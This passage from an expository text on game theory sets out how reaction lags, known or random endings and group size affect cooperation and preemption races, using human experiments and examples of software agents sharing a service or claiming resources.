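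This holds even if A doesn't know B's cutoff. Friedman and Oprea show that, for any probability distribution of B's cutoffs, the advantage of flooding earlier disappears as the lag goes to zero. Their result is close to Simon and Stinchcombe's prediction, and they also measure how far a real lag might move players away from it.

### How much cooperation to expect

Agents that tolerate small losses may still choose different cutoffs. To predict how long cooperation lasts, Friedman and Oprea consider a population of players with various cutoffs. They keep only the distributions of cutoffs in which every cutoff in use does at least as well as cooperating to the end.

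Compare flooding at time s with cooperating to the end. The agent that floods at s is the one that exploits its partner, not the one that suffers, which is worth (T − S)τ. But it also gives up R − P for all the time between s and the moment when its partner would have flooded. The earliest cutoff that anyone uses, s_L, is the point at which these amounts balance. It must therefore come before the average cutoff by

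(T − S)τ/(R − P).

With payoffs of 14 and 4 and a lag of 0.6 seconds, this gap is 1.4 seconds.

If the cutoffs are spread evenly between s_L and the end, the average lies halfway along this window, so the window is twice the gap:

s_L = 1 − 2(T − S)τ/(R − P).

Cooperation in a pair stops at the earlier of the two cutoffs. The chance that both fall after some time m is ((1 − m)/(1 − s_L))². Setting this to one half gives 1 − m = (1 − s_L)/√2, and the median share of the game that a pair spends cooperating is

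1 − √2(T − S)τ/(R − P).

The table applies the formula to Friedman and Oprea's four sets of payoffs. A lag of 7.5 seconds is one eighth of the game, the same lag players would have if they moved in eight rounds.

| T, P | Longest tolerable lag, unknown end | Predicted cooperation, known end, lag 0.6 s | Predicted cooperation, known end, lag 7.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14, 4 | 55 s | 97% | 59% |
| 18, 4 | 34 s | 96% | 47% |
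| 14, 8 | 24 s | 90% | 0% |
| 18, 8 | 13 s | 87% | 0% |

Friedman and Oprea's measured medians were mostly close to these predictions. A higher P is especially damaging to cooperation because R − P is in the denominator. When mutual flooding yields 8 answers a second, an agent that ends cooperation too soon loses only 2 answers a second.

The payoff S doesn't affect the grim-trigger threshold, but it also matters when the agents know when their interaction will end. Without a known end, an agent deciding whether to start flooding expects its partner to hold back, so it has no reason to consider S, the payoff from being exploited. If the end is known, the agent must consider that its partner may flood first.

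The formula assumes that both players start by cooperating, use only cutoff strategies and have the same lag. It also assumes that they choose their cutoffs independently, that the cutoffs are spread evenly, and that everyone accepts losses of the required size. Friedman and Oprea also drop a term that they treat as proportional to τ². The term is actually proportional to τ, because the cutoffs fall within a window only a few lags wide, but it is small. For payoffs of 14 and 4, including it narrows the window from 4.7 lags to 4.3.

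### Where the argument can break down

An exact maximiser acts on any gain, even one as small as 2.4 answers. If both agents plan to flood at the same moment, either can gain (T − R)τ by moving its cutoff one lag earlier. This gain is the same at every step, so if it is enough to move the agents once, it will move them all the way to the start, even though each agent loses (R − P)τ with every step they both take. Cooperation between exact maximisers therefore unravels at any positive lag.

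The result therefore depends on whether the lag or ε shrinks first. Cooperation is an ε-equilibrium if the lag is short enough for a given ε, but at any fixed lag a small enough ε rules it out. Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson (2002), in *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria*, prove a general version of the result for a fixed lag. They show that in any finite game, the pure ε-equilibria they study coincide with the exact subgame-perfect ones once ε is small enough. Human behaviour fits the approximate theory better. In Calford and Oprea's timing game, exact theory predicted a collapse with any amount of inertia, but play approached the continuous-time benchmark as inertia shrank.

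Beliefs about the other player can also restore unravelling in Friedman and Oprea's model. The earliest cutoff lies a fixed gap before the average one. If most players choose early cutoffs and only a few choose late ones, the average moves towards the start of the window, and the window must widen to preserve the gap. With the easiest payoffs and a lag of 0.6 seconds, the window is 14 seconds wide instead of 2.8 if the average lies one tenth of the way along it. The window is as long as the whole game if the average lies less than about one fortieth of the way along. Friedman and Oprea consider such distributions unlikely, because early cutoffs are riskier and most players in their experiment chose late ones.

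Cooperation unravels completely only if agents are very confident that others will flood early. Suppose A thinks B will probably flood at the start, but may be committed to cooperating until provoked. With the same payoffs and lag, flooding at once gains A at most 14 × 0.6 = 8.4 answers if B floods early, but loses A 354 if B is committed. A therefore does better to cooperate to the end than to flood at once if the chance that B is committed exceeds about 2.3 per cent. In an influential 1982 model by David Kreps and colleagues, doubts of this kind explain cooperation between exact maximisers. According to Friedman and Oprea, the model also implies less cooperation as T or P rises.

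Friedman and Oprea consider only cutoff strategies and do not fully justify this choice. Real players can also test each other with short floods, apologise by returning to cooperation, or forgive. Friedman and Oprea conjecture, but do not prove, that strategies with these additions would eliminate the rest, and that simple cutoffs would then be best when the lag is negligible.

Parilina and colleagues provide some support from games with rounds. In their strategies, both players flood for a limited number of rounds after the first defection and then resume cooperation, but any later defection ends cooperation for good. Without discounting, the punishment must last at least (T − R)/(R − P) rounds to cancel the defector's gain, which is one round for payoffs of 14 and 4 and four rounds for payoffs of 18 and 8. Enough time must also remain afterwards for the injured player to prefer cooperation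 to flooding. In a 60-round game, players can punish a first defection this way as late as round 57 with the first pair of payoffs and round 51 with the second. Like grim trigger, this strategy is an ε-equilibrium once ε reaches T − R, so forgiving the first defection does not require players to tolerate larger losses.

Permanent flooding is also an ε-equilibrium for every ε, because it is an exact equilibrium. The case for cooperation depends on the difference in risk, since an agent that tries to cooperate with a permanent flooder loses only (P − S)τ, or 2.4 answers, before it reacts.

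### Whether software agents would pass up a small gain

People may ignore a gain of half a per cent because they don't notice it or don't care. Neither reason applies to a program that is designed to maximise its total and can calculate the best moment to flood. For a program that learns by trial and error, however, ε can represent the gains that are too small to detect in noisy training.

Suppose an agent's total varies by a standard deviation of 30 answers from game to game because of other traffic. The agent would have to play about 1,250 games with each plan to distinguish a gain of 2.4 answers from chance at two standard errors. If the lag were ten times shorter, the gain would be 0.24 answers and the agent would need about 125,000 games with each plan. Fast reactions therefore make a last-moment defection less profitable and much harder to discover. But more training keeps lowering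 the effective ε, and a language model that can reason from the rules may find the defection without training.

When the agent makes its decision also matters. Mailath and colleagues distinguish between valuing a deviation at the start of the game and valuing it when it would occur. In their example, with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1, defecting in the last round gains one unit. With a discount factor of 0.95 and 100 rounds still to come, that unit is worth only 0.006 at the start, so a player who tolerates a loss that small would commit to cooperating throughout. When the last round arrives, the gain is worth a full unit. If deviations are valued this way and the tolerated loss, ε, is below 1, the only equilibrium is to defect from the beginning. A small ε therefore describes a program whose plan is fixed at launch better than it describes an agent that reconsiders every few seconds.

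Mailath and colleagues also show that a pure strategy profile is an ε-equilibrium by the stricter test exactly when it is a subgame-perfect equilibrium of some game whose payoffs differ from the original game's by at most ε/2. Cooperation can therefore be exactly rational if the payoffs differ slightly from those in the model. On the shared service, an operator could create such a difference by deducting 2.4 answers from whichever agent floods first. With a lag of 0.6 seconds, this deduction would cancel the gain from a last-moment flood, and it equals 0.4 per cent of what each agent earns by cooperating.

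The time agents spend calculating can help sustain cooperation. In *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Mor and Rosenschein consider software agents that need one tick for every comparison they make and earn nothing while they calculate. Grim trigger needs one comparison per tick, to check the other agent's last move. An agent that wants to defect only on the last tick must also compare a counter with the length of the game. The extra comparison makes it miss a move, and its partner responds to the pause by defecting. Cooperation to a known end is then an exact equilibrium if R is positive. The assumption that each comparison takes a tick hardly fits an agent that can set a timer, which runs separately and takes almost none of the agent's time. It is more plausible when a language model has to deliberate before each change of plan.

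Some agents may follow a rule that ignores the clock, such as an instruction to hold back unless the other agent floods. Seven (2026), in *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games*, proposes a simple Nash equilibrium, in which players apply common behavioural rules across their decisions. Grim trigger by both players for H rounds is such an equilibrium exactly when (H − 1)(R − P) ≥ 2(T − R). The factor of 2 arises because a player cannot single out the last round and can only add a small chance of defecting to every round. A defection then loses, on average, the cooperation of half the H − 1 rounds after the first. Three rounds are enough for payoffs of 14 and 4, and nine for 18 and 8. A clock in the agent's prompt could undo this result by letting the agent write a special rule for the end.

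Agents that misjudge the time may cooperate for a different reason. In Cheikbossian and colleagues' model, with payoffs of 5, 4, 1 and 0, a player who thinks the last round has come may be a round early, on time or a round late. Defecting on time gains 1. Defecting a round early brings 5 + 1 instead of 4 + 4, a loss of 2. Defecting a round late changes nothing because the game is over. If the three cases are equally likely, defection loses 1/3 on average, so both players can rationally cooperate to the end. This result doesn't hold against an opponent that knows the time exactly.

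Even a precise deadline may not cause unravelling unless it is common knowledge, meaning that both players know it, know that the other knows it, and so on without end. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds makes cooperation possible. Two agents that receive their deadlines from different operators could easily lack this common knowledge.

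Evidence that language models keep cooperating does not yet show which of these explanations applies. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports average cooperation rates between 89 and 95 per cent through all 15 rounds of a dilemma. The original analysis compared these rates with the defection that backward induction predicts. The corrected version withdrew the comparison because the prompts had given the models the current round number but not the length of the game, and conditional cooperation can be an exact equilibrium when players do not know when the game will end.

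## What people do in continuous-time dilemmas

When players know when a game will end, backward induction predicts defection throughout, while the approximate theory based on reaction lags predicts cooperation until shortly before the end. Friedman and Oprea tested undergraduates at the University of California, Santa Cruz. Each student played at least 32 one-minute games, with a new anonymous partner each time, and so had plenty of chances to learn to defect. From the thirteenth game on, when behaviour had settled, pairs spent a median of 89 per cent of the minute in mutual cooperation in continuous time, compared with 25 per cent when the minute had eight steps and zero in the one-shot form.

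### Speed, payoffs and very small stakes

The table lists these medians by payoffs, with R = 10 and S = 0 throughout. The figures in brackets are the reaction-lag formula's predictions.

| T, P | Continuous | Eight steps | One-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14, 4 | 93% (97%) | 75% (59%) | 0% |
| 18, 4 | 89% (96%) | 50% (47%) | 0% |
| 14, 8 | 91% (90%) | 0% (0%) | 0% |
| 18, 8 | 81% (87%) | 0% (0%) | 0% |

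Raising either T or P greatly reduced cooperation in the eight-step games. In continuous time, only raising both made a statistically clear difference.

The formula looks a little more accurate here than it is, because two errors partly cancel out. It assumes that both players cooperate from the start, but the computer chose the starting actions at random, so only about a quarter of games began with mutual cooperation and the other pairs took a few seconds to reach it. Pairs then kept cooperating longer than the formula predicts. With payoffs of 18 and 8, the median pair last cooperated at about second 57.5, rather than the predicted 52.4.

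The stakes were also tiny. A full minute of mutual cooperation earned each student 50 cents. With T at 14, a perfectly timed last-moment defection added about a fifth of a cent (0.4 per cent) in continuous time and 2.5 cents in the eight-step game. Students may not have cared about a fifth of a cent, and the experiment can't show whether they would pass up 0.4 per cent of a large sum.

### How pairs start, test each other and stop

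Of the pairs that did not start in mutual cooperation, 95 per cent reached it, after a median of 2.9 seconds. Typically, one player switched to cooperation first and the other soon followed. The first player risks little by switching, because they can switch back almost at once if their partner does not follow.

In nearly half the cases, neither player broke off cooperation before the minute was up. In another 30 per cent, one player broke it off once, typically with two or three seconds left, and the other responded after a median of 0.62 seconds.

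Earlier breaks in cooperation rarely lasted. A player might defect at second 35, see the partner do the same within a second, and go back to cooperating, and the partner would then follow. Friedman and Oprea interpret such episodes as tests of the partner's attention. When someone defected before the last ten seconds, the defector returned to cooperation first in 82 per cent of cases, and the partner did in another 16 per cent. The mathematician John Nash had expected similar behaviour in a 100-round dilemma. He thought players would roughly follow grim trigger, with some aggression near the end and an occasional earlier defection to test the other player's response.

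About one case in eight involved three or more breaks. Some players repeatedly defected for an instant and returned before their partner could react, earning a fraction of a cent each time. In other pairs, both players switched back and forth, losing 1 to 3 of the 10 points they could have had. Friedman and Oprea attributed most of this to slips and boredom.

### From two steps to sixty

Friedman and Oprea derived their formula after seeing these results, so its fit to them is weak evidence. They then ran three more sessions in which the same students played with 2, 4, 8, 15, 30 and 60 steps per minute, in varying order, with T at 18 and P at 4. For these payoffs the formula predicts no cooperation with 2 or 4 steps per minute, and cooperation rates of 47, 72, 86 and 93 per cent with 8, 15, 30 and 60.

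Cooperation never developed with 2 or 4 steps. It then rose with the number of steps, and at 60 steps it was close to the level in continuous time. The medians for the share of time spent cooperating and for the last moment of cooperation were close to the predicted line, on either side of it.

Players moved simultaneously in each round, so people don't need asynchronous moves to cooperate at nearly the continuous-time rate. Sixty rounds were enough to reach that rate, which supports the idea that cooperation depends on how short the reaction lag is relative to the length of the game.

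### Fixed and random endings

A known end should reduce cooperation more than a random one, because backward induction works only from a known end. *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó, 2005) confirmed this for games played in rounds. In this experiment with 390 students in Los Angeles, some games had exactly four rounds. Others continued after each round with probability 3/4, which also gives an average of four rounds. After the first few games, 46.2 per cent of players cooperated in the first round when the end was random and 34.6 per cent when it was fixed. By the fourth round, the figures were 34.6 and 10.6 per cent. Cooperation in the fixed games also fell with experience, from about 32 per cent in the first game to 21 per cent in the tenth.

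Bigoni and colleagues made the same comparison in nearly continuous time, with 240 participants in Bologna. Each participant played 23 games against 23 different people and could switch action at every tick of 0.16 seconds. Participants used touch screens so that nobody could hear a partner switch. Games lasted 20 or 60 seconds, either exactly or on average with a random ending. For an average of 20 seconds, the computer had a 0.8% chance of ending the game at each tick. The table shows the share of time that players cooperated across all 23 games.

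| Length | Fixed end, mean (median) | Random end, mean (median) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 65.5% (84.0%) | 66.9% (84.8%) |
| 20 seconds | 63.3% (79.2%) | 52.3% (47.0%) |

In the long games, the type of ending made no real difference. In the short games, a fixed end produced more cooperation, the reverse of what Dal Bó found. The long games with a fixed end reproduced the Santa Cruz result, with median cooperation of 91 per cent from the thirteenth game on.

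As players gained experience, they kept cooperating until closer to the end. In the first six long games with a fixed end, cooperating pairs stopped for good an average of 17.7 seconds before the end, compared with 7.1 seconds in the last five. In the short games, the average fell from 7.4 to 3.8 seconds. Players also responded faster to a defection, but the change remains after Bigoni and colleagues control for reaction time.

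### Why short random games slow learning

None of the equilibrium theories predicts that a fixed end will help cooperation. Bigoni and colleagues look instead at how people learn. At first, between 25 and 41 per cent of players in each condition used strategies that amount to constant defection. Most players later adopted conditional cooperation, but more slowly in the short games with a random end. In the last five games, 15 per cent of players in that condition were still using constant defection, compared with 1 to 7 per cent in the others.

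The proposed mechanism is reinforcement learning, in which people repeat actions that have earned them a lot. In the model, a player's chance of cooperating in the next game depends on the player's earnings per second so far from cooperating and from defecting. Once the model includes these earnings, the estimated gap between short random games and long fixed ones shrinks by about three quarters and is no longer statistically significant. Other learning models might fit as well, since the experiment wasn't designed to tell them apart.

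Very short games make defection look attractive. The payoffs were T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −2. A constant defector who meets a conditional cooperator earns 2 a second until the cooperator responds, after about a second and a half, and nothing afterwards. Over a fixed 20 seconds, this averages 0.14 a second. When the length is random, some games stop before the response or soon after it, and in those the defector averages close to 2 a second. Across many random-length games, the mean of the defector's per-second averages is 0.48.

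If π is this mean and p is the chance that the partner is a conditional cooperator, cooperating conditionally yields p − (1 − p)π per second and defecting yields pπ. Cooperation is therefore better whenever p is greater than π. This means a player must expect almost half of all partners to be conditional cooperators in short random games, but only 14 per cent in short fixed games, 21 per cent in long random games and 6 per cent in long fixed games.

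This calculation gives a two-second game as much weight as one that lasts a minute, but the players were paid according to their total points. In a short random game, a defector can expect about 3 points against a conditional cooperator, while mutual cooperation brings 20. Measured in total points, cooperation needs only about a 15 per cent chance of meeting a conditional cooperator to be worthwhile, almost the same as with a fixed end. The calculation explains the difference only if people judge a strategy by its points per second in each game rather than by total points.

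Games with a random ending are both unpredictable and unequal in length, so an extra treatment separated the two. New participants played games of the same lengths as those in the short random condition, but were told each length in advance. They cooperated 57.1 per cent of the time, compared with 52.3 per cent in the random games and 63.3 per cent in the fixed ones. Bigoni and colleagues conclude that unpredictability reduces cooperation more than unequal length does. Announcing the length closes about 60 per cent of the gap between random and fixed games after adjustment for players' characteristics, but less than half of it in the raw means. First moves are clearer evidence, since 78 per cent of players began by cooperating when they knew the length, compared with 66 per cent when they didn't. Players who knew the length also began by cooperating more often when the game was longer.

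### A smooth limit or a different kind of game

Friedman and Oprea's results suggest that play in rounds approaches continuous play as the rounds get shorter. Bigoni and colleagues disagree, because the effects of a fixed ending and of experience both reverse between rounds and continuous play, and they warn against applying findings from games played in rounds to fast interactions.

An effect can change direction without a sudden break, though, because a quantity that changes smoothly can pass through zero. The two experiments on endings also differed in how many chances players had to respond. Dal Bó's fixed games gave players four moves, while the 20-second fixed games in Bologna left room for about 14 responses, since a cooperator took about 1.4 seconds to respond to a defector. Dal Bó's four-round game is closer to the four-step minute in Santa Cruz, where players also failed to establish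 cooperation. The ending may also matter less when games in rounds are long. Bigoni and colleagues cite a 2012 experiment by Normann and Wallace in which pairs played 22 rounds before different ending rules took effect, and the rules made no significant difference to cooperation.

The payoffs from defecting at different times can explain why experience has opposite effects in rounds and in continuous time. When a minute is divided into eight steps, defecting one step before a partner gains 5 per cent of the cooperative total if T is 14 and 10 per cent if T is 18, which a player can notice and learn to take. In continuous time, the equivalent gain is a fraction of a per cent, while defecting far too early loses much more. In the long Bologna games, a player who defected 17.7 seconds before the end against a partner willing to cooperate throughout lost about 14 of 60 possible points. Players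 would then learn from experience to wait longer, until the remaining difference was too small to notice. This explanation does not require a sharp boundary between rounds and continuous time.

So there is good evidence for a smooth change in the amount of cooperation, and the reversals don't refute it. None of these experiments tested this directly by comparing fixed and random endings in games ranging from four steps to several hundred.

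Habits carry over from one kind of game to another, so reaction speed is not the whole explanation. Cheng and Zhao (2025) found in *Fostering cooperation through continuous time experience in finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* that people who had already played in continuous time cooperated more in later games with rounds. Experience with rounds did not reduce cooperation in continuous time.

### Larger groups

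With more than two players, fast reactions help much less. In *Continuous Time and Communication in a Public-goods Experiment*, Oprea, Charness and Friedman (2014) had groups of four play a ten-minute public-goods game, in which each player decides how much to contribute to something that benefits the whole group. Each player had 25 tokens. A token was worth 1 point to its owner if kept, and 0.3 points to each of the four players if contributed. Each player would get 30 points if everyone contributed everything and 25 if no one contributed, but a player lost 0.7 points on each token they contributed.

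In ten one-minute rounds, the median contribution was 0.7 tokens. In continuous time, the median was 3.9 tokens, and contributions declined as the game went on. The difference between the medians was not statistically clear, with only five or six groups in each condition. When players could also chat freely, the median was 10.75 tokens in rounds and the full 25 in continuous time. A menu of fixed messages, such as "go left" to ask a player to contribute less, had no significant effect.

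Oprea and colleagues attribute the difference to coordination. In a pair, a brief switch to cooperation is an obvious invitation to the other player. In a group of four, the others may not know whom the signal is for, or may wait to see if someone else responds. Cooperation among only three players is also not enough, because if the fourth contributes nothing, each of the three gets back only 0.9 points per token. In continuous time without chat, the median player's contribution moved up and down by a total of 609 tokens in ten minutes, compared with 105 with chat. Three of the continuous-time groups made agreements among all four members and kept them to the end. In the games with rounds, groups made three such agreements before the late stages and broke two of them.

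These payoffs were much less favourable than those in the two-player experiments, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of group size. Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025) address this problem in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, using continuous-time games without a known end. As they add players, they hold constant the payoffs when everybody cooperates, when nobody does, and when one player acts alone. This keeps the minimum patience required for cooperation the same, yet cooperation still falls as groups grow. They attribute this to greater uncertainty about what the others will do. Cooperation also fell sharply when players could choose any level of it rather than all or nothing, so the sliding scale in the public-goods game may also have made cooperation harder there.

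### Losing track of time

Cheikbossian and colleagues propose a model in which players cooperate in fast games because they might defect too early by mistake. They illustrate the difficulty of timing with a six-second animation that a person has to stop three steps before the end. This is easy when the animation has ten steps but hard when it has 200, because each step then lasts only 0.03 seconds. Timing errors become more likely as steps get shorter, so the model could explain why cooperation rises gradually.

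The existing data only partly fit the proposal. Its pure-strategy equilibria are cooperation throughout and defection throughout, and any plan to defect partway unravels. In Santa Cruz, however, about half of the cases included a break, usually near the end. People also cooperated almost as much with 60 one-second steps as in continuous time, even though an on-screen clock makes it fairly easy to tell one second from the next. Practice should improve a player's timing and restore the temptation to defect, but practised players in Bologna cooperated for longer.

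Cheikbossian and colleagues plan an experiment that would test the idea without relying on players' sense of time. Players would take numbered turns, but chance would decide whether each player's sequence started early or late. Uncertainty about the end can also come from private information. Salmi (2024), in *Private Information about the Game Horizon*, shows that cooperation is possible when each player privately knows a deadline by which the game must end, even if the deadlines are very closely correlated.

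### What carries over to software

In Santa Cruz, the human reaction time of 0.6 seconds was about 1 per cent of the length of the game. That ratio carries over to software, although 0.6 seconds itself has no special significance there. A coding agent that takes 4.3 minutes to finish a request, the average in the developers' logs described earlier, would have to share a service with another agent for about seven hours to reach the same ratio. Agents, like the students, would lose little by offering to cooperate, but one of them has to make the offer. The students did so within seconds, whereas two programs that both start by defecting and wait for the other to change will keep defecting.

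Software can also defect briefly, though not out of boredom. A program that learns by trial and error tries actions at random, and a language model may misread its partner. The students resumed cooperation after most early breaks. Under strict grim trigger, the first break would have ended cooperation for good, so programs that explore or make mistakes need a strategy that can resume cooperation after a defection.

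The results on endings depend on learning across many games. An agent that starts every job with no memory of the last one cannot learn this way while in use, although its training may have taught it something similar. If developers score each training game by its average payoff per second, very short games make defection look almost as attractive as the calculation for Bologna implies. Scoring by total payoff removes most of that distortion.

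## Preemption: when each agent wants to move just before the other

An agent that floods the shared service can stop, and its rival can respond by flooding too. But an agent that buys the last ticket or signs a ten-year lease can't undo it, and its rival may have no reply that recovers the loss. If the prize also grows while everyone waits, the agents are in a preemption game, in which all gain by waiting but each wants to act just before the others.

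Three payoffs describe such a game at any time t. L(t) is the leader's payoff from moving first and alone at t. F(t) is the follower's payoff from its best reply to that move. M(t) is what each player gets if both move at t. Moving first is an advantage whenever L(t) is greater than F(t).

### How joint waiting unravels

In this invented example, a cloud provider starts with a pool of 60 spare processors and adds 4 an hour for ten hours. Agents A and B may each submit one claim, on the hour, and can't withdraw it. The first to claim gets three quarters of the processors then in the pool, and the other gets the rest. If they claim together, they split the pool equally, so each gets 50 if both wait ten hours.

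If B plans to claim at hour 10, A can claim at hour 9 and get three quarters of 96, or 72. If B expects this, B does better to claim at hour 8 and get 69. In general, if both plan to claim at hour k, each expects 30 + 2k processors, but either could get more, 42 + 3k, by claiming an hour earlier. So both claim at hour 0 and get 30 each.

Shorter steps don't remove the incentive to preempt. If the agents could claim every second, A could claim one second before hour 10 and still get almost 75 processors instead of 50. In the prisoner's dilemma, the gain from a last-moment defection was (T − R)τ, which shrinks with the reaction lag. Here the gain stays close to 25 processors however fast B reacts, because B can't recover the processors A has taken.

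### Where leading and following pay the same

In some races, the first move comes after the start of the game, because an agent that moves very early can lose more than it gains. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole studied this case in 1985, using two firms that can each adopt a new technology whose cost falls over time. *On Preemption in Discrete and Continuous Time* (Steg, 2016) restates their model. The following example is a simplified version without discounting.

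A and B sell the same data service until day 10. Each can lease a fast dedicated line once, for all the remaining days. The lease costs the square of the number of days left, so it costs 100 on day 0, 64 on day 2 and 16 on day 6. An agent earns 12 a day while it is the only one with a line, 8 a day once both have one, and nothing without one.

If B already has a line and A leases one with s days left, A makes 8s − s². This is highest at s = 4, which is day 6, so the follower waits until then and makes 16. A leader that leases at or before day 6, with s days left, makes 12(s − 4) + 32 − s². The leader therefore makes (s − 4)(8 − s) more than the follower, and this difference is positive only between day 2 and day 6.

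| Day of first lease | Leader, L | Follower, F | Both at once, M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 16 | −20 |
| 2 | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| 3 | 19 | 16 | 7 |
| 4 | 20 | 16 | 12 |
| 5 | 19 | 16 | 15 |
| 6 | 16 | 16 | 16 |

If A could be sure of going first, it would lease on day 4 and make 20. But B would rather lease shortly before A than follow, so A has to go earlier, and then so does B. This continues back to day 2, when the leader and the follower would make the same amount. One agent leases on day 2, the other on day 6, and both make 16. Because of competition, the leader makes 4 less than it would have if it could have waited until day 4.

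Faster reactions make no difference here either. A knows that even if B learns of A's lease within a microsecond, B's best reply is to wait four days, because leasing a second line on day 2 would leave B with 0 instead of 16.

### Many rounds within one instant

It is harder to explain why anyone would lease at exactly day 2. The leader's payoff is still rising then, so A would prefer to hesitate unless B might get in first. Suppose B leases at random, at rate λ per day. By waiting a short time dt, A gains L′(t)dt, where L′ is the rate at which L rises, but with probability λdt it loses L − F. A is therefore willing to move only if

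λ ≥ L′(t)/(L(t) − F(t)).

This rate is about 10 a day at day 2.1 and about 100 a day at day 2.01. The required rate "explodes" where L equals F, according to *Symmetric Equilibria in Stochastic Timing Games* (2015). The rates near day 2 are so high that B would have to lease at exactly day 2 with certainty. By the same reasoning, A would have to do the same, and each would get 0 when it could have had 16 by holding off. Ordinary continuous-time strategies therefore can't produce the outcome that the argument about leading and following predicts.

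The difficulty doesn't arise in a game played in rounds, because each agent can lease with some probability in every round. To keep this possibility in continuous time, Fudenberg and Tirole added a number α(t) to each strategy and imagined an endless sequence of rounds that all take place at clock time t. In each round, each player moves with its own probability α(t), until somebody moves. If A's probability is x and B's is y, then A moves first and alone with probability x(1 − y)/(x + y − xy), and both move together with probability xy/(x + y − xy).

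In equilibrium, α must make each player indifferent between moving and waiting. Moving in the current round pays (1 − α)L + αM. Waiting pays F, because the other player will move in a later round at the same clock time. Setting these equal gives

α = (L − F)/(L − M).

If the agents somehow reached day 4 with neither holding a line, α would be (20 − 16)/(20 − 12) = 1/2. A would lease alone, B would lease alone, or both would lease at once, each with probability 1/3. Each agent's average payoff would be (20 + 16 + 12)/3 = 16, the same as from following. At day 2, α and the chance of a collision are both zero, and each agent is equally likely to lead.

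Fudenberg and Tirole justified this method by analogy with games played in rounds. Steg later proved that on any time grid, the game has exactly one symmetric subgame-perfect equilibrium, and that its outcome approaches the one their method gives as the grid gets finer. There are also asymmetric equilibria in which the firms take turns being ready to adopt. These may not approach any single outcome, because the result depends on the sequence of grids and on which firm starts.

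*Subgame-Perfect Equilibria in Stochastic Timing Games* (Riedel and Steg, 2014) extends the method to players who differ and to payoffs that change at random. A strategy consists of a probability distribution over times to act and an α for moments when the player is sure to act. In one example, an American and a European can each grab a dollar, which the European must change into euros at a fluctuating rate X. If both grab at once, each pays a penalty of 1 in their own currency. In equilibrium, the American grabs with probability X/(1 + X) in each round and the European with probability 1/2.

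Each player's probability of grabbing depends on the other's prize, because it has to keep the other indifferent. This can produce a poor allocation. If X = 3, as could easily happen when two software agents value the same server differently, the player with the prize of 3 gets it alone one time in seven, and the player with the prize of 1 gets it alone three times in seven. They collide in the remaining three sevenths of cases. Averaged over all cases, both make zero. Riedel and Steg call the risk of a collision "the price of preemption". Players could avoid it if one always grabbed and the other always held off, but they would first have to settle who gets which role.

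A race can also start before both players have a first-mover advantage. In another of Riedel and Steg's examples, one firm already has the technology to launch a new product, and its rival will catch up at some random moment, after which competition destroys the gains from waiting. In every equilibrium, one of the firms therefore invests before that moment, even though each firm's payoff from leading is rising on average. Rapsch's extended time axis addresses questions that both Riedel and Steg's framework and Fudenberg and Tirole's leave open.

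### When an immediate reply protects waiting

A small change to the leasing example makes it possible for both agents to wait. Suppose each agent also earns 3 a day from an older service until either of them leases a line. The leader's advantage still begins on day 2, and a race to that day now leaves each agent with 3 × 2 + 16 = 22. If both wait and lease together halfway through day 8, each makes 3 × 7.5 + 8 × 2.5 − 2.5² = 36.25.

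Neither agent can gain by breaking such an agreement if replies are instantaneous. Before day 6, a leader can make at most 34.25. After day 6, a second line is worth leasing immediately, so the other agent would follow at once and the first would get no time alone. For the same reason, any joint date from about day 6.1 to day 7.5 is an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Tirole found equilibria of this kind in their model.

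Late joint leasing is not an exact equilibrium on any time grid, but Steg notes that it is a limit of ε-equilibria. If the agents need an hour to reply, an agent that leases an hour before the agreed time gains about 0.17 out of 36.25. This gain is proportional to the reply time.

Simon and Stinchcombe analyse several variants of the preemption model, including one in which two firms choose when to enter a market. The first to enter earns more while it is alone, and the second suffers a lasting loss proportional to the other's head start, so the second wants to enter as soon as the first does. If it can reply instantly, there is no head start, L(t) equals M(t), and both can wait until the time that is best for them jointly. Immediate entry is also an equilibrium, but deleting weakly dominated strategies, as in the prisoner's dilemma, leaves only entry at the jointly best time.

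Waiting is therefore stable when the follower wants to reply at once and its reply ends the leader's advantage. In the leasing example, the first condition fails on day 2, since the follower prefers to wait. In the processor pool, the second condition fails, since the follower would reply at once but the leader would still keep three quarters of the pool. No player in these games can reverse a move, so irreversibility alone doesn't cause a race. It does make mistakes more serious, because a pair that stops cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma can start again, whereas one premature entry ends the waiting for good.

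### An experiment with a clock that freezes

Calford and Oprea tested the theory with 274 students at the University of British Columbia, using a game adapted from Simon and Stinchcombe's. Each of two players chooses when to enter a market. If both enter when a share t of the game has passed, each gets 120(1 − t) − 100(1 − t)² points. Each gets 20 points if they both enter at the start, and 36, the most they can get by entering together, if they both enter 40 per cent of the way through.

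A player gains a lot by entering before a partner who reacts slowly. In one version, Calford and Oprea divided a 60-second game into 15 rounds of four seconds. If one player was waiting to enter at the 40 per cent mark, a partner who entered one round earlier would get 62 points instead of 36. Backward induction then predicts immediate entry, and in continuous time subgame perfection predicts the same for any reaction lag, however short. If reactions are instant, players can enter together in equilibrium at any moment up to the 40 per cent mark.

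People need about half a second to react, so an ordinary continuous-time experiment can't test instant replies. Calford and Oprea solved this by pausing the game for five seconds when one player entered, which let the other player react without any game time passing. If the other player entered during the pause, the software treated the two entries as simultaneous.

Other versions had no freeze and ran for 10, 60 or 280 seconds. A half-second reaction takes up 5 per cent of the shortest game but only about 0.2 per cent of the longest. Every student played 30 games, with a new random partner each time. Once one player enters, the other's planned entry time can't be observed, so the medians below come from a statistical method that accounts for these missing times. Both time columns give the share of the game that had passed.

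| Version | Reaction lag, share of game | Median entry time | Time when entering becomes the safer choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds in rounds | 6.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 seconds, continuous | 5% | 2.2% | 0% |
| 60 seconds, continuous | 0.8% | 18.8% | 19.8% |
| 280 seconds, continuous | 0.2% | 32.5% | 30.8% |
| 60 seconds, clock freezes | 0 | 39.2% | 40% |

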